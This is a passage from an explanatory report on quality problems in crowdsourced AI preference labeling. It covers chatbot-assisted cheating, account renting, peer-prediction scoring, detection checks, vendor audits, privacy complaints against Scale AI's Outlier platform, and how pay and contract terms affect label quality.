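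AI suggestions can also mislead a lab about its own models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 people, AI suggestions swayed annotators' labels and made the annotators more confident. When the researchers graded AI models against the assisted labels, accuracy scores on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lab that relied on such labels could mistake a change in the labels for an improvement in its model.

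### Rewarding truthful answers without an answer key

Economists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, that reward truthful reports when nobody knows the right answer. One version gives a contributor credit when their answer matches a colleague's answer to the same question, and subtracts credit when it matches the colleague's answer to a different question. If everyone always chooses the first answer, their answers match just as often across different questions, so they earn nothing.

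Labelers who copy a chatbot defeat this rule because their answers change with the question. To fix this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer collect its own chatbot answers and compare only questions on which the chatbot made the same choice.

Suppose the chatbot prefers A in every comparison in a set. Two people who copy it always agree, on the same question or on different ones, so their score is zero. Suppose also that 90% of people prefer A in half of these comparisons and 40% do in the other half. Two honest people agree 67% of the time on the same question and 54.5% of the time on different questions. They each score 12.5 points, the difference between those rates, because their answers contain information that the chatbot's do not.

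Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the rule on 10,461 preference comparisons by replacing some real contributors with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and others mostly gave the most common answer. On average, the rule ranked a real contributor above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, simple agreement scored 40% or less, which is worse than guessing. The rule usually beat its older version with chatbot answers to only half of the questions, so a lab would not need to generate them for every task.

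This is the most promising way to score preference labels without known answers, but it has only been tested on simulated cheats using older models. Some real contributors scored below the average cheat, so paying or dismissing people by this score alone would be unfair. In the main test, the buyer and the cheats used the same model, and the method was less reliable when the models differed.

A team that shares human judgments would also be hard to catch, since its members would agree in ways the chatbot could not predict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models instead of workers, proves guarantees against a single deceiver but not against collusion. A vendor could reduce the risk by comparing contributors only with people recruited separately, though hidden middlemen make it hard to know who was recruited separately.

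### Timing, attention checks and AI detectors

Someone who labels a four-page lease comparison in two minutes probably hasn't read it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers cited unusually fast work as a sign, and about a third cited similar answers from several workers. But a careless contributor can easily leave the page open for 12 minutes, so a normal completion time is weak evidence of care.

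Typing patterns are harder to fake. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged text that appeared too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. This check flagged none of the 211 people they tested in person, but it caught every commercial AI agent that worked alone. When a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas, the check caught it only 63% of the time. In preference labeling, the check can cover only the written reason for a choice, since choosing A or B takes one click.

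Copying and pasting is also an ambiguous sign. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some participants may use AI just to translate instructions or improve their English. Rilla and colleagues warn that automated tools may learn to imitate human typing and mouse movements. Recording these signals is a form of worker surveillance, which the law limits.

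Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against AI. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, while AI models can reliably follow complex instructions. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks and other quality tests (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*).

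Programs for detecting AI-written text are also unreliable. They do much worse on reworded text and unfamiliar kinds of writing, and an editor can mix human and AI sentences. Rilla and colleagues add that commercial detectors are opaque and may fail on text from new models. Only five of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had used an AI-text detector.

Prolific got better results when it tested its own detector on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The detector made no mistakes, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific then used it to compare 13 survey companies. It flagged under 1% of answers from 12 of them and 16% from the other, Mechanical Turk.

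Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, paid for the study, and outside researchers cannot examine the detector. The detector made no mistakes on 124 human surveys, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 2.4%. At that rate, a vendor with 10,000 honest contributors would wrongly accuse about 240 of them.

A perfect AI detector would still miss careless people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that supposed bots were often people in other countries with limited English. He also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale.

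### Testing the vendor

A lab can test a vendor more cheaply than the vendor can test every contributor. Giving 40 golden questions to each of 500 contributors takes 20,000 labels, while checking the vendor's overall work may take only a few hundred. The table gives rough costs for an order of 20,000 comparisons at $6 each, or $120,000, assuming that each label made by the lab's own staff costs $20 in staff time.

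| Test | Approximate extra cost | Prediction it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide 200 known items in the order | $1,200 for the labels, plus $12,000 for three staff members to settle each answer | Vendors optimize the figures they are paid on |
| Send 1,000 of the same comparisons to a second vendor | $6,000 | Vendors optimize the figures they are paid on |
| Have staff relabel 300 delivered comparisons | $6,000 | Effort shrinks to what vendors check |

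Suppose the vendor reports that its contributors get 90% of known items right, but they get only 80% of the lab's hidden items right. With 200 items spread across many contributors, chance would rarely produce so large a gap if the two sets were equally hard. The lab should draw the hidden items from its normal supply of prompts and avoid reusing them, so that the vendor can't recognize them. A gap would show that the reported figure is misleading, though the vendor might believe it.

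A lab can avoid the expense of establishing correct answers by sending the same comparisons to two vendors. If people split 75 to 25 on each comparison, careful contributors at the two firms should agree about 62.5% of the time. Lower agreement would be suspicious, but the lab couldn't tell from it which vendor is worse. Agreement of 95% would also be suspicious, because contributors at both firms may be using the same chatbot, or some may work for both.

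Relabeling a sample of comparisons in-house can help a lab detect careless or automated labels. The lab can choose the sample after the vendor delivers its work, so the vendor has no hidden test items to recognize. To test whether labelers are careful only on work the vendor checks, staff could relabel 150 comparisons that the vendor had reviewed and 150 that it had not, without knowing which were which.

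The sample should consist mostly of clear comparisons. When 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, staff and careful contributors should agree 82% of the time. If half of the unreviewed labels were random, agreement on those labels would drop to 66%, and the lab could usually detect that difference with 150 comparisons in each group. When careful people split 75 to 25, agreement would drop only from 62.5% to 56%, so the lab would need a much larger sample. Staff may also have different tastes from the lab's customers, so a contributor who disagrees with staff is not always wrong.

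The closest published equivalent of these tests is a study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, which gave the same survey to people on seven platforms and to the 211 people tested in person. More than 16% of the in-person group failed some of the tests meant to catch AI. Without that group, the researchers could have mistaken a hard test for evidence of widespread cheating.

The tests also worked better when they were secret. They caught every agent built by six experts who had not seen the survey, but not the one whose designer knew the tests. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tests regularly. A lab that uses monthly checks to measure quality drift should likewise replace the items with equally difficult ones.

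None of these checks identifies the person who made a label, so a lab needs other evidence to test the predictions about middlemen and accounts.

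## Which changes to pay, contracts and identity checks would reduce farming?

A vendor can discourage account renting by making banned accounts harder to replace or by narrowing the pay gap between countries. Suppose a Kenyan who could earn $2 an hour under her own name uses a Canadian account that pays $10. She and the account's owner have an extra $8 an hour to share, so a $70 replacement account pays for itself after about 9 hours of work. If stricter identity checks raised the replacement cost to $200, they would need 25 hours to recoup it. If the vendor instead raised Kenyan pay to $8, they would need 35 hours. With both changes they would need 100 hours, which gives the vendor much longer to catch them before they break even.

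### What identity checks and bans achieve

To open an Outlier account, a contributor submits a name, address, tax details and photo ID, and confirms a phone number. Outlier also tries to block people who hide their location with a VPN. The six Kenyan taskers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch said they got around location blocks with residential proxies, which make a user appear to be connecting from someone's home.

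Photo ID is a bigger obstacle, because a tasker needs a real resident of the right country to provide it. But if that person agrees, the documents are genuine and will pass the check. Repeated face scans are a bigger obstacle still, though they should reduce sales of accounts more than rentals. Someone who bought an account outright will fail a later scan if the seller has disappeared, but an owner who rents out his account for half the earnings will scan his face whenever the platform asks.

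This fits the prediction that enforcement changes the form of farming more than its amount. Gold farmers found new routes after bans, and Kenyan taskers turned to foreign accounts after Remotasks left the country. But Mugo, the organizer whose 40 accounts were blocked, had no accounts left when he spoke to the reporters, so the bans had apparently stopped his team's work for a while. Nobody has published the price or number of rented accounts before and after a crackdown, so the claim about amount is untested.

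### Who loses access by mistake

Communications Workers of America, a union, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. Of these, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of the suspended workers received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months, until a friendly manager intervened. Another worker described a man who lost access to an account with close to $1,000 in it and waited two years to get it back.

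The survey can't show how many of these people had broken a rule. It also reached workers through social media and worker networks, which may over-represent those with grievances. But even a fairly accurate check can lead a vendor to suspend many honest people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contributors rent out their accounts, and a check flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. If the vendor suspends everyone flagged, it suspends 196 honest people and only 160 renters.

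Wrongful bans also weaken the deterrent, because a contributor who expects to lose her account however carefully she works has less reason to protect it. Appeals would help, and they need not take much staff time. At half an hour each, appeals from all 356 people in the example would take 178 hours.

Vendors often refuse to explain suspensions because an explanation could teach cheats what to avoid. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the survey's researchers that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A vendor could tell a contributor which rule she is accused of breaking, and let her respond, without revealing how its software flagged her.

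### The complaints against Scale AI

Stricter checks also require more personal data. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses Scale of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through "an invasive biometric verification to earn money".

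*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each complaint represents one worker. The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, repeated face checks by the verification company Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead, and authorities in four countries could reach different conclusions.

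According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged a worker's typing and cursor movements. The Dutch complaint includes a record of connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and other companies. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It cited contributors' consent and said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate payment. By early November, no regulator had ruled.

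Popular AI describes a separate screen-monitoring tool, which Scale disclosed in an August 2026 notice. On some projects, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute. One screenshot showing a serious violation can lead to suspension or withheld pay. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on those projects. Scale's public reply stresses consent, but for this tool the notice relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights.

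A screenshot can reveal a chatbot open beside the task, and a face scan can confirm that the account's owner is still involved. An advertising tracker that sends LinkedIn a record of which page a worker is viewing has no obvious use for either purpose, so regulators could probably ban such trackers without making farming easier.

Face checks could also be less intrusive. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* discusses a proposed change to EU privacy law that would permit biometric identity checks when the person has sole control of the data or of the means of checking it. For example, a worker's phone could compare her face with a stored image and send the vendor only a yes or no. This would protect her biometric data, but an owner could still help a tasker.

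### Does better pay produce better labels?

Experiments suggest that raising the rate may do little for quality. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that people on Mechanical Turk did more work when paid more per task, but the work was no better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The payment scheme mattered more than the rate, as paying for each completed word puzzle produced better results for less money than paying for each word found.

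*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work, also on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved results on tasks where extra effort made a difference, such as proofreading, and had no effect on others. A bonus should therefore help when labelers have to read a lease, but do little when they compare two answers that differ only in tone.

Neither experiment tested hourly pay or preference labels. Indirect evidence suggests that hourly pay alone doesn't make everyone careful. Agreement fell among students who were paid by the hour to label Setswana tweets, and Xu and Malkin suspected widespread AI use on Mechanical Turk even though they paid $15 an hour.

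The case against bonuses for volume is clearer. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters interview with Thomas Le Bonniec, a researcher who studied Outlier for two years. Based on interviews with workers, he said Outlier had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. If each task took 12 minutes, like the lease, one careful person would need 40 hours, so only people who skimmed or shared an account could earn the bonus. Someone who spent two minutes on each task would finish in under seven hours, and three people sharing an account could do all 200 carefully in a little over 13 hours each. One person could earn the bonus honestly if the tasks were short enough, but it would still reward rushing. Dropping such bonuses would save the vendor money and slow delivery somewhat.

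### Paid training and realistic time limits

Unpaid work can also push a contributor's actual pay well below the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British student who did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier and 12 hours of unpaid training. Including the training, his $15 an hour came to $11.25, less than the minimum wage. In the American survey, 56% of independent contractors said they received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

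Paying for training would make honest work more attractive, but it could create a new payout to farm. Felix, who claimed to obtain ten accounts a day, could collect $300 a day if each new account earned $30 for two hours of training. A vendor could avoid this by paying for the training only after a contributor's first few tasks pass review, so honest newcomers would still be paid, but later.

Unpaid waiting for tasks also reduces hourly pay. Survey respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. A worker with both medians who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents waited longer.

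Time limits can make careful work impossible. More than half of the workers with target times said the targets were often too short. One reviewer said he received five minutes' pay for checking a video, even when it lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for the time already spent.

Humans in the Loop, the Bulgarian company that works with refugees, sets piece rates to match its minimum hourly pay. Alyanak and colleagues report that its partners first run short trials with workers to find out how long an item takes. The company has also agreed to ask workers how much time they spend redoing rejected items. A vendor could set rates this way at the start of each project for little more than the cost of the trial. Slow and difficult items would still pay less per hour than easy ones unless the vendor also varied the rate.

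### Steady work and smaller pay gaps

Steady work gives contributors something to lose if they are caught skimming. In the earlier example, a contributor earning $10 an hour had no reason to skim once getting caught cost her more than $28. If her next-best job pays $7 an hour, a vendor that guarantees her 160 hours of work gives her $480 to lose at the start. With nine hours left, she has only $27 to lose, so the guarantee works best if careful contributors can expect a renewal.

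A vendor that guarantees a contributor paid hours takes on the risk of having no tasks for her. If it has no work for her in 15% of those hours, each useful hour costs about 18% more. Vendors now shift this cost onto contributors, who wait without pay.

Narrowing pay gaps between countries could make labeling much more expensive. Suppose a project buys 80% of its hours at $2 and 20% at $10, for an average of $3.60. Raising the lower rate to $8 would more than double the average, to $8.40.

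But a vendor that hires through rented accounts is already paying the higher rate. If a Kenyan mathematician works through a Canadian account that pays $10 an hour, and the account's owner keeps half, the vendor could hire him directly for $6. He would earn $1 more an hour, and the vendor would save $4 and know who did the work. This works only if the vendor accepts Kenyan contributors and the lab doesn't need Canadian preferences. If it does, the vendor would have to keep the pay gap and check identity more strictly.

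Equal pay would also leave some renting in place wherever tasks are scarce.

### What contracts can require

Labs could require vendors to name every subcontractor. Teams that now work through rented accounts could then apply openly, and the vendor could test them and pay them directly. Teams that can't pass the tests, or whose organizers would lose most of their share of the pay, would stay hidden. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google's AI projects, hires some of those workers through at least seven staffing firms. Communications Workers of America suspects that this makes the firms compete by cutting labor costs.

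Limiting the number of middlemen would protect workers' pay. If each middleman keeps 20%, a $10 payment shrinks to $8 after one and $5.12 after three. But the limit can apply only to middlemen the vendor knows about, and a strict limit might encourage the others to stay hidden.

Audit rights let a lab ask workers how much pay they received. A random sample of 1,000 replies would usually estimate the share of workers with a problem to within about three percentage points, so a vendor with hundreds of thousands of workers wouldn't need to ask 10% of them, as Humans in the Loop does. Such a survey could expose excessive deductions by known partners, but it would reveal little about rented accounts, because the account's owner would answer the questions.

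A lab can also withhold part of a vendor's payment until it has checked the labels. Suppose the lab orders a million labels at $6 each, withholds 10% of the price, and finds that 10% of the labels are random. It can keep the withheld $600,000 if the vendor doesn't replace the bad labels. Replacing them at $4 each would cost the vendor $400,000, so the vendor would lose less money by replacing them.

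The lab could measure the problem by having staff relabel clear comparisons. If 10% of the labels were random, agreement with staff would fall from the 82% expected of careful contributors to about 79%. The lab would need roughly 580 comparisons for that drop to be twice the typical variation due to chance, which would cost $11,600 at $20 each. The vendor would be right to object if the lab chose the comparisons after seeing the results or kept changing its instructions, so the contract should set the instructions and the method for choosing comparisons in advance.

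Holding back contributors' pay is riskier. Few of them can wait weeks for money, and a vendor that keeps the earnings of people it suspends has a financial reason to suspend them just before payday. A contract could require the vendor to pay for accepted work on time and have a third party hold disputed earnings until someone has heard the appeal.

### Direct employment

A vendor that employs its labelers can train them over months and knows who they are, particularly if they work in an office. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms that offer data work or content moderation. Of those that indicated where people work, 87% did at least some of the work on site. A supervisor there can see whether the right person is at the desk, but not whether she has read the text she is labeling.

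Employment doesn't guarantee good conditions. About four-fifths of the workers in the American survey were already employees, and the part-timers among them earned a median wage of $14.60, compared with $20.50 for independent contractors. But employees have legal rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay that contractors lack. In a California lawsuit filed in December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former contractor, accused Scale of misclassifying its workers to avoid providing these protections.

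A small full-time staff can handle regular labeling orders. If a lab orders 20,000 comparisons a month and each takes 12 minutes, the work takes 4,000 hours, or about 27 employees working 150 hours each. With wages of $20 an hour and another 30% for taxes, benefits and supervision, each label would cost $5.20, compared with $4 for a label from a contractor.

The cheaper labels may cost more overall. If a share r of them are random, the lab needs 1 / (1 − r)² times as many to learn the same amount. At $4 each, contractors' labels cost more overall than employees' labels once about 12% of them are random, if the employees are always careful. Employees could become careless too, so the lab would have to check both groups.

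Employment is less suitable for sudden or unusual orders. An order of 200,000 comparisons in one month would take 267 full-time people, whom the vendor might not need a month later. The vendor also wouldn't employ a specialist in condensed matter physics for two days' work. It could employ a core team for regular work and recruit contractors for the rest.

The table gives rough judgments of how each change compares with open recruitment, in which anyone can sign up and start soon afterward.

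| Change | Incentive it alters | Added cost | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | Makes new accounts harder to get | Low | Slight delay |
| Repeated face checks | Makes bought accounts less useful | Low in money, high in privacy | Interrupts work |
| Paid training and timed trials | Makes honest, careful work pay better | Low to moderate | A few days at the start |
| Guaranteed hours | Gives contributors more to lose | Moderate | Faster once hired |
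| Smaller pay gaps | Reduces the profit from renting | High, except where it replaces rented accounts | None |
| Declared subcontractors | Gives hidden teams a legitimate way in | Low | Delay while the vendor checks them |
| Part of vendor's fee held back | Makes bad labels costly to deliver | Low | Later payment, not later delivery |
| Direct employment | Makes a good record worth keeping | Moderate to high | Slow to expand |

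### Fraud or poor working conditions?

Vendors mostly treat farming as fraud. When asked about it, Outlier and Scale describe identity checks, monitoring and bans. Labor researchers and unions attribute much of the poor work to how vendors treat workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that labeling platforms have been "predicated on wage theft" from the beginning because they leave workers to train themselves without pay. According to the news agency AFP, his research found that labelers are generally aged 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education.

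The American survey supports several parts of this explanation. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A former Outlier worker with a background in business said a reviewer without one had marked down her answer. When workers like her wanted to appeal, managers told them to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Even honest workers will make mistakes if they misunderstand the instructions.

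The survey did not measure label quality, so it cannot show how much labels would improve with better pay and instructions. Vendors' lists of suspected cheats count accusations without showing how many were correct.

Both explanations are right about some people. Fraud explains a Canadian who collects half the earnings from work he never does, and bad instructions explain why someone given five minutes to read an essay grades it poorly. It's harder to predict the behavior of the many contributors in between, who might be careful on a steady, well-run project and cut corners on one that could end tomorrow.

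A vendor could test these explanations by randomly assigning workers on one project to three groups. One would get guaranteed hours, paid training and realistic time limits, another would get stricter monitoring, and the third would get both. The vendor could then compare how the groups did on checks that workers couldn't recognize. If monitoring alone did as well as the combination, that would favor the fraud explanation. If monitoring mainly drove people away, the labor researchers would have the better case.

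Several changes make sense whichever side is right. Clear standards help honest workers and make deliberate cheating easier to prove. Timed trials stop vendors from setting time limits that only workers who skim can meet. A fair appeals process lets honest workers return while keeping real offenders banned. If vendors declare their subcontractors, labs can see who is doing the work and auditors can check what those people earn. The two sides would still disagree about constant screen monitoring, which vendors consider protection and noyb considers illegal surveillance. They would also disagree about higher pay in poorer countries, which would remove much of the reason to rent an account but make labels more expensive.
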